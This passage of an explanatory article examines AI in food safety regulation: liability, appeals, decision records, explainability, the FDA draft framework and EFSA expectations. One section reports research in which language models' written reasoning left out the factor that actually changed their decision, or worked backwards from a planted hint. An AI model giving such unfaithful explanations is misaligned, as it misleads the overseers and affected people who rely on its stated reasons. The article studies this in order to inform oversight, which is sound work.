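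Choosing which takeaway to visit first does not in itself decide that anyone has broken the law. The authority still needs people who can judge what they find, and councils use a Food Standards Agency standard to assess whether their officers are competent for each task. In the United States, FDA staff can use AI in an "assistive capacity" for reviews, inspections and investigations, according to Keller and Heckman.

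A business can appeal against an improvement notice to a magistrates' court, or to the sheriff in Scotland, within one month or by the deadline in the notice, whichever is sooner. Under Regulation 2017/625, an authority that acts against a breach must give its reasons in writing and tell the business about any right of appeal. A model score of 0.83 would be a poor reason, since the business couldn't tell from the number what it had supposedly done wrong. If an officer closes a kitchen with an emergency notice and the court isn't satisfied that there was a health risk, the authority must compensate the owner.

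These rights protect businesses against false alarms. Hardly anybody can appeal against a missed breach, because the importer whose spoiled meat the software cleared has no reason to complain, and the people who will eat it don't know. A consumer group could in principle ask a court to review an authority's policy of clearing goods automatically, but it would first have to find out what had been cleared under it. The law therefore gives an authority more reason to worry about wrongly stopping food than about wrongly clearing it, although wrongly clearing it is usually more dangerous.

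### What the software supplier owes

A contract can require the vendor to pay the food company, but it can't transfer the food company's duties under food law. The FSA Science Council wants contracts between food businesses and suppliers to specify who validates a tool, who updates it and what the supplier must disclose about its performance. Armstrong told New Food that companies buying tailor-made systems should secure explanations of the output, access to operating records and support after the system goes live. The article adds that a contract may also need to cover model changes, revalidation and cooperation after an incident.

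Small businesses rarely get such terms, because customers have little power to negotiate with the providers of mass-market assistants. Software contracts often cap the supplier's liability at the fees paid. If the korma factory pays £20,000 a year and a recall costs £500,000, a cap of one year's fees would let it recover at most 4% of the loss. Under British law, a supplier can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, but a cap on liability for lost stock can be valid if it is reasonable.

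The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that reach the market or enter service on or after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Injured people won't have to prove that the maker was negligent, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can sometimes presume a defect when the technology makes one too difficult to prove.

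Only individuals can claim compensation under the Directive. A customer poisoned by the korma could claim for her injury, but the factory couldn't use the Directive to recover the value of its destroyed trays. Her claim would be easier against the factory than against the software's maker, because the food itself was defective. To succeed against the maker, she would have to show that the software's defect led to the defect in the food.

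A vendor might argue that its software only gave information when it reported "batch passed". In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it had printed harmful advice about putting grated horseradish on the skin, and the new Directive keeps the principle that information is not a product. The argument seems unconvincing for software that opens the warehouse gate by itself, and more plausible for a chatbot that answers a question about cooking times. So the vendor's liability may depend partly on how much the factory delegated to the software.

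In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes the korma's producer liable for injury without proof of negligence. It is unsettled whether downloaded software counts as a product under that Act. The Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law in England and Wales, planned to consult on product liability in the second half of 2026.

### Does food law need new rules for AI?

The FSA Science Council found no evidence at present that AI requires new food safety regulation. It also quoted the Law Commission's warning that autonomous and adaptive AI could create situations ["where no natural or legal person is liable"] for the harm. These views conflict less in food than elsewhere, because every product has a responsible operator under food law before anything goes wrong.

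Suppose the korma factory and its software vendor both test and check the release software carefully, but an update introduces a rare error that neither could reasonably have found, and twenty people fall ill. Those people can claim compensation from the factory without showing that anyone was careless. In a prosecution, the factory might succeed with its due diligence defence. If it did, nobody would be convicted, because the vendor committed no "act or default". This is a gap of a kind, and it would also exist if a well-maintained thermometer had failed without warning. Parliament chose in 1990 not to convict businesses that had taken proper care.

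A bigger problem is that no food rule makes the vendor test its product or warn customers about a fault. Vendors are held responsible mainly through contracts and lawsuits, usually after the damage. A large manufacturer can insist on test results, but a bakery with six employees can't. If that bakery has no insurance and closes, a right to compensation from it is worth little. If four hundred bakeries use the same software, each is responsible for checking it, though none of them can. The Council's answer is independent testing standards and a voluntary code of practice led by the industry. Legally requiring vendors to disclose known failures would protect the smallest businesses better, but the law would need to define clearly which tools it covered.

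The Council's finding also applies only to the AI tools known when it wrote, and only if human accountability remains central. A factory that lets software release food on its own is outside what the Council had in mind, but current food law doesn't forbid it. The Council's first recommendation is therefore important, because it asked the FSA for guidance telling food businesses that AI must only support decisions.

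The FSA doesn't appear to have issued that guidance. In September 2026, Pierce told the agency's Board that all six of the Council's recommendations "have been considered" as part of its continuing work on AI, which leaves open whether the agency accepted them. The Food Standards Agency's *Cell-Cultivated Products Sandbox extended by a year* describes several guides the agency has meanwhile produced for companies that grow meat from cells. The agency's recent announcements listed with that release, up to 1 December, include nothing on AI for food businesses.

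The Food Standards Agency could also address the question in its wider reform. It is exploring national regulation of some large businesses, which would use more of the companies' own data and assurance systems alongside in-person inspections. If a supermarket's data has already passed through an AI system, the regulator will inherit that system's errors. AI wasn't among the areas the agency listed when its Board agreed the programme's scope in March. However, Grylls reports that a technical advisory committee is now working through the detail of each change, which leaves time to add AI before the public consultation.

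## What must a regulator be able to see?

If regulators rely more on companies' own data, they will need to check what AI systems have done to it. People often call this "transparency", but the word can cover four different demands, and a company can meet one without meeting the others.

### Four demands

Transparency means knowing what a system is and where its limits are. For the soft drink company's software, this includes knowing who made it, what the company uses it for, how many breaches it missed in tests and which documents it reads badly. Traceability means being able to find the data and the version of the rule that produced a particular result. Explainability means knowing why the system gave that result, and reproducibility means getting the same result again from the same input.

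| Demand | At an inspection | In an appeal | In an outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | What does the system decide, and what does it get wrong? | Was it suitable for a case like this? | Could it have missed this hazard? |
| Traceability | Which specification and which legal limit did it use? | Did the authority use the right documents? | What else passed under the same faulty version? |
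| Explainability | Why did a batch with a gap in its record pass? | What exactly did the business do wrong? | Why did the unsafe batch pass? |
| Reproducibility | Does a new run give the recorded verdict? | Does a second run support the decision? | Does the fault recur, and does the repair stop it? |

A general description of a system doesn't explain any single result. EFSA's register of its own AI uses, for example, can list a tool and the person responsible for it, but a company that disagreed with one of the tool's results would need information that explains that result.

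In an outbreak, traceability is the most urgent need. Suppose an update on 2 March makes the korma factory's software treat missing probe readings as 70°C, and customers fall ill on 20 March. If every release record includes the software version, the factory can list the affected batches within minutes, and investigators can work out later why the update went wrong. Otherwise the factory has to recall 18 days of production or guess which batches are affected. Food law already requires businesses to trace ingredients back to suppliers, and they need to trace batches back to software versions in much the same way.

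In an appeal, the reason matters most, and a complete list of software versions won't tell a takeaway owner what she supposedly did wrong.

### Kinds of explanation

A rule trace lists each condition that a program tested and the result. For the drink, it would show the food category, the total of 180 mg/l, the limit of 150 mg/l and the failed comparison. In a rule-based system these are the steps the program actually took, so the trace accurately describes how it reached its verdict, but it doesn't show whether the programmer misunderstood the law.

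A cited clause gives the legal basis for a verdict. The reader can look it up but still has to decide whether it applies. For example, a system might cite a real sentence from the European Commission's guidance on compound foods, but that sentence doesn't make the drink lawful.

Feature-importance scores suit models that learn from past cases, such as the FDA's import models. Suppose the average shipment has a 5% chance of failing a test and the model gives one shipment 22%. The scores might attribute nine of the 17 extra percentage points to the importer's past violations, six to its short trading history and two to the type of product. The importer could then object that the violations belonged to another company with a similar name. But the scores explain only an estimate of risk. They can justify taking a sample but not declaring the food unlawful, because they don't show what is in the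 container.

A language model can also explain its answers in ordinary prose. These explanations are the easiest to read and can cover any kind of case. However, the model generates them the same way as the rest of its text, and they may not describe how it reached the answer.

### When the written reason leaves out the cause

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on decisions about job candidates, loans and university admissions. They made pairs of applications that differed in one respect, and looked for pairs in which the model accepted one and rejected the other. Another language model then checked whether the tested model's written reasoning cited the difference as a factor.

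The loan test used applications with an added sentence about the applicant's religion. Over 2,500 applications, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped cited religion. In one pair with identical finances, the model rejected one applicant and approved the other. Its explanation for the rejection was the applicant's debts, and its explanation for the approval was that good credit outweighed them. A reviewer who read only one of these explanations would probably have found it convincing.

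The effect was small, the loan applications were synthetic, and the models date from around 2025. In many other combinations of model and factor, the factor that influenced the decision did appear in the reasoning. Still, the influences missing from the reasoning included English proficiency and the formality of the writing, which vary a lot between suppliers' specifications. An AI system that checks food specifications might judge a clumsily translated one more strictly than a polished one and give some other reason, though nobody appears to have tested this.

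The wording of a request can also determine the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards from the hint and produced an intermediate value of 0.8 that led to 4. A developer who asks a chatbot to "confirm that this drink complies" gives it a similar hint, and the chatbot might construct a carry-over argument to support that conclusion.

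Many newer models write working notes before they answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that models acknowledged a hint the researchers had planted in about 87.5% of these notes, but in only about 28.6% of final answers. These figures come from keyword searches, a crude method, but the gap is large enough that a company should keep the notes, if the model's provider supplies them, as well as the final answer.

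An explanation can be incomplete without being false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) sampled many explanations for the same question and measured how often at least one in a group mentioned the hint. When the hint was attributed to a professor, this happened in nearly 90% of groups of 16 for one small model, but in less than 50% for two others. This suggests that some explanations had simply left the hint out. For two other kinds of hint, larger groups made little difference. Either way, a regulator has a problem if the only explanation on file omits the factor that changed the verdict.

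### Changing the input

Changing the input and checking whether the answer changes is more reliable. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code that generates random numbers, giving the wrong range in 26 out of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30. The arithmetic was the same, so the names must have caused the mistake.

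An assessor could test the drink software by removing the fruit preparation from the recipe, which should change the verdict from fail to pass, and then by changing only the supplier's name, which should not affect the verdict. The automated investigations by Karvonen and colleagues each included 5 to 15 such experiments and cost about one or two dollars, so cost shouldn't stop an authority from testing a disputed case.

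Looking inside the model currently seems less useful for this purpose. Karvonen and colleagues tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, and none helped another AI system predict which changes to the input would alter the model's behaviour. The tools' output often included both the feature and the behaviour but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. The tools did better in earlier studies, in which researchers had trained a model to hide something.

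For many food decisions, the regulator doesn't need to know how the model reached its answer. An assessor can check the sum of 140 and 40, and compare the limit and its footnote with the law. If both are correct, it doesn't matter whether the model first guessed "fail" and then looked for support. Courts assess a human inspector's decision in much the same way, from the written reasons and the evidence.

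This kind of check is better at finding wrong steps than missing ones. A report that compares 140 with 150 contains no arithmetical error, even though it leaves out the fruit, so the system should list every ingredient and what it did with each one. For an image of a carcass, there may be no calculation to check, so the regulator has to rely on the picture and the system's tested error rates.

### A decision record for the soft drink

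A decision record is the stored account of one decision. The example below is for the invented drink and uses invented dates and version numbers for the company's own files.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Fruit-flavoured soft drink, recipe version 3, for sale in the EU, checked 14 July 2026 at 10:42 |
| Inputs from the recipe | Sodium benzoate 165 mg/l; fruit preparation 8% by weight; no preservative in any other ingredient |
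| Input from the supplier | Benzoic acid 500 mg/kg in the fruit preparation; specification of 2 March 2026, page 2, scan attached |
| Rule and version | Regulation (EC) No 1333/2008, Annex II, Part E, category 14.1.4: 150 mg/l as free acid; consolidated text of 18 February 2026 |
| Interpretation | The fruit's preservative counts towards the limit (Article 11(3)); no carry-over exception (Article 18); approved by the company's food lawyer |
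| Software | Language model for reading documents, version 5.1; fixed program for the calculation, version 2.3 |
| Calculation | 165 × 122.1 ÷ 144.1 = 140 mg/l; 8% of 500 = 40 mg/l; total 180 mg/l |
| Output | Fail, 30 mg/l over the limit |
| Confidence | Scan clear; category clear; Article 18 open to argument; fail stands unless the fruit preparation contains 125 mg/kg or less |
| Person's decision | Recipe rejected at 15:05 by a named assessor, who had opened the scan |
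| Person's reasons | Supplier confirmed by phone that it adds 500 mg/kg; development to try 125 mg/l of sodium benzoate, subject to shelf-life tests |

The confidence field contains no percentage because a figure such as "94%" would mix up the risk of misreading the form with the doubt about Article 18. Knowing what would reverse the verdict is more useful. The company's own preservative leaves room for about 10 mg/l from the fruit, which corresponds to 125 mg/kg in the fruit preparation. The supplier's declared figure is four times that, so a small error in it wouldn't reverse the verdict.

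A misread recipe could matter more, because if the software read 165 as 105, the total would be about 129 mg/l and the drink would pass. The record should therefore keep the original of every document, including the recipe, so that an inspector can compare the extracted number with the one on the page. Nobody should be able to overwrite the record. If the supplier later corrects its figure, the company should add a new entry and keep the old one, because investigators need to know what the assessor saw in July.

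Participants in the FSA Science Council's workshop proposed many of these fields. They wanted systems to link each judgement to its source and identify the assumptions behind it, as a human auditor must support a claim with evidence. They suggested that port systems should give a confidence score and a reason, and that businesses should date-stamp any use of AI in a risk assessment. Standards bodies could also publish changes in machine-readable form, which would make the rule version easier to keep up to date.

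The participants wanted logs of challenges and overrides, rules about who may challenge a result, and a way to pass disputes to someone more senior. If the assessor had overruled the fail because she thought Article 18 allowed the fruit's preservative, an inspector could search the logs for other drinks she had approved on the same grounds.

Complete paperwork is weak evidence of control if nobody understands it. In April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to a drug manufacturer that had used an AI tool to write its specifications, procedures and control records. According to Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* (2026), investigators found gaps in the validation of its manufacturing process, and company representatives allegedly said they did not know about the requirements because the AI had not flagged them. The article advises companies to keep evidence that human reviewers find and fix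 gaps in AI-generated documents. The phone call to the supplier in the drink company's log is that kind of evidence. Three hundred approvals in a day without comments would suggest that nobody was checking.

### Is reproducibility the regulator's concern?

Workshop participants disagreed about what a regulator must be able to see. One accepted transparency and traceability but called reproducibility "the AI business, not the FSA's responsibility". They also disagreed on whether AI risk assessments need new standards. Some feared that unnecessary standards would hamper innovation, and the tools are changing so fast that a standard could soon be out of date.

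The participant has a point if reproducibility means making a language model return exactly the same words. That is an engineering problem, and regulators don't expect identical wording from human auditors either.

But an unstable verdict makes enforcement harder. If a system fails the drink in 90% of runs and passes it in the rest, any two runs will disagree 18% of the time, even if nobody has changed anything. An inspector who reruns a recorded "pass" and gets a "fail" then can't tell whether the company altered the record or the system gave a different answer. The regulator would also struggle to show that a repair had worked, because the fault might disappear in one run and return in the next.

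A reasonable compromise would require that another competent person can reach the same verdict from the record, and that the company knows how often repeated runs give different results. The first requirement is easy to meet for the drink because a fixed program does the calculation. For the language model that reads the forms, the company should store the model's version, instructions, source passages and output. If the provider withdraws the model a year later, the inspector can still compare the stored output with the scanned forms.

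### Trade secrets and small businesses

A full decision record contains the recipe and the supplier's data, and a full description of the system might contain the vendor's secrets. Inspectors already handle confidential recipes. Section 32 of the Food Safety Act 1990 lets an authorised officer who enters premises inspect a food business's records and check the operation of computers used for them. An officer who discloses a trade secret learned there commits an offence, except when the disclosure is made in the course of duty. These powers help less when the software runs on a vendor's servers elsewhere, so the food company's contract should guarantee inspectors access to the records and to a test version of the system.

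An inspector can usually check a system using a test version, without seeing the vendor's code or learning how the model works. She can leave the preservative field blank or enter an expired limit and see what happens. Trade secrecy doesn't justify hiding known failures, such as treating a blank field as zero.

Authorities, too, have a reason to keep the formula for a risk score secret. An importer who knew every factor could arrange its paperwork to stay below the threshold, and a port participant warned that people always look for new ways to bypass systems. An authority could tell an importer which facts it used in that importer's case without publishing the whole formula. If the authority can't give adequate reasons for an enforcement decision without revealing the vendor's secrets, it shouldn't base the decision on that system.

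Few small businesses have anyone who can describe a model's training data, but the vendor could do that once for all its customers. If 400 bakeries use the same label checker, each needs only a copy of the vendor's description and test results, plus its own decision records, which the software can mostly fill in. Writing a reason for each of 40 recipes a month, at two minutes each, would take a bakery 80 minutes.

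Regulators already reduce record-keeping for some small firms. The FDA's Food Traceability Rule exempts restaurants and food shops that sell no more than $250,000 of food a year. DLA Piper's *Food And Beverage News And Trends* (2026) reports that in October the agency proposed not to enforce the rule against certain others with sales of up to $1 million. The rule does not concern AI, and sales would be a poor guide to how much an AI record should contain, because an undeclared peanut is just as dangerous from a small bakery as from a large one. It would be safer to require a full record for allergens from every firm and much less for minor label errors.

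### The FDA's draft framework for medicines

For medicines, FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) develops this idea further, proposing that companies supply more evidence for an AI model when a wrong answer would do more harm. According to FDA's announcement, the draft draws on what the agency has learned since 2016 from over 500 submissions, for drugs or biological products, that included AI components.

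The draft has seven steps. The company states the question it wants to answer, describes exactly what the model will do, and assesses the risk. It then plans how to show that the model can be trusted for this use, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is good enough.

The risk depends on model influence, which is how much the model's output counts compared with the other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how serious a wrong decision would be. In one hypothetical example, a model alone decides which patients in a drug trial can go home after a dose and which must stay in hospital for 24 hours. Model influence is high because nothing else informs the decision, and decision consequence is high because a patient sent home by mistake could have a life-threatening reaction. The overall risk is therefore high.

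The other example is closer to a food factory. An AI camera system checks whether every vial of a drug contains the right volume. A wrong volume would be serious, but the factory also measures a representative sample from each batch. The draft therefore rates the model's influence as low and the overall risk as medium.

That rating seems generous for a fault that affects only a few vials. Suppose 18 of the korma factory's 1,800 trays are undercooked and a laboratory tests ten trays. The chance that the sample includes an undercooked one is only about 10%. Laboratory testing would be a good second check if a kettle ran cold for the whole batch, but if the faults were scattered, the release software would in practice be the only check on most trays.

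For a high-risk model, the FDA may ask for a long list of information, including the model's design, its training data, and its performance on independent test data, with confidence intervals. For certain low-risk models, it may ask for very little. If a person works with the model, the company should test the two together. A food regulator that adopted this approach should treat a manager's signature as reducing the software's influence only if tests showed that managers catch its errors.

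When the evidence is too weak, the company can provide other evidence, test more, add controls, change the model or give up the proposed use. It also has to monitor the model afterwards and may have to repeat some tests when the model changes. In the korma factory, adding a second temperature probe might be cheaper than collecting thousands more test batches.

The framework is not binding, and the US health department's guidance database lists the FDA document, issued in January 2025, as a draft. It covers human and animal drugs and biological products, but not food. In August, an FDA discussion paper (2026) suggested another framework with two axes of risk, but for medical devices that use generative AI. The agency has a separate web page for AI in food. Keller and Heckman's summary of the page's November update describes the agency's own uses of AI and mentions no disclosure duties for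 food companies.

In the meantime, food companies have to rely on informed guesses. Willette Crawford, a food safety consultant interviewed in IFT's *Beyond the AI Hype*, expects regulators to ask what the system is for, where its data comes from, how it was validated, how the company uses its output, and who is accountable. She also expects them to ask for records of overrides and changes. Most of this would fit in the vendor's description and the decision record.

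### What EFSA asks of applicants

EFSA does not appear to have published guidance on how applicants should disclose their use of AI. Its general guidance covers study design, data standards and how to prepare applications. A company seeking approval for cell-grown chicken presumably has to meet the same scientific standards whether a person or a model produced the data.

Stephen O'Rourke, a regulatory consultant quoted in FoodNavigator's *How AI can get your novel food approved faster*, says regulators want "full transparency" about what data went into a model, how the developers trained it and how they verified its predictions. He expects EFSA to reject a dossier if the model's decision-making is opaque, but says the agency is open to AI when applicants justify their models properly. This is a consultant's account, so applicants should confirm the details with EFSA before submitting.

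The amount to disclose should depend on what the AI did. If it only corrected a dossier's grammar, EFSA has little reason to ask about its training. The FDA's draft similarly excludes using AI to write submissions, provided this doesn't affect safety, quality or the reliability of study results. But a model that summarises thirty toxicology studies and leaves one out has changed the evidence, even if the company considers this drafting. The applicant should list all thirty studies and have a toxicologist check the summary against them.

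Some companies already use AI to simulate how much of a new food different groups of people would eat. O'Rourke says regulators expect to be able to trace the data, assumptions and method behind these simulations. The applicant for the cell-grown chicken should therefore keep the model version, the instructions and the food consumption data. Then, if the model assumed toddlers eat 20 grams a day but surveys showed 40, EFSA could double the estimated exposure without rebuilding the model.
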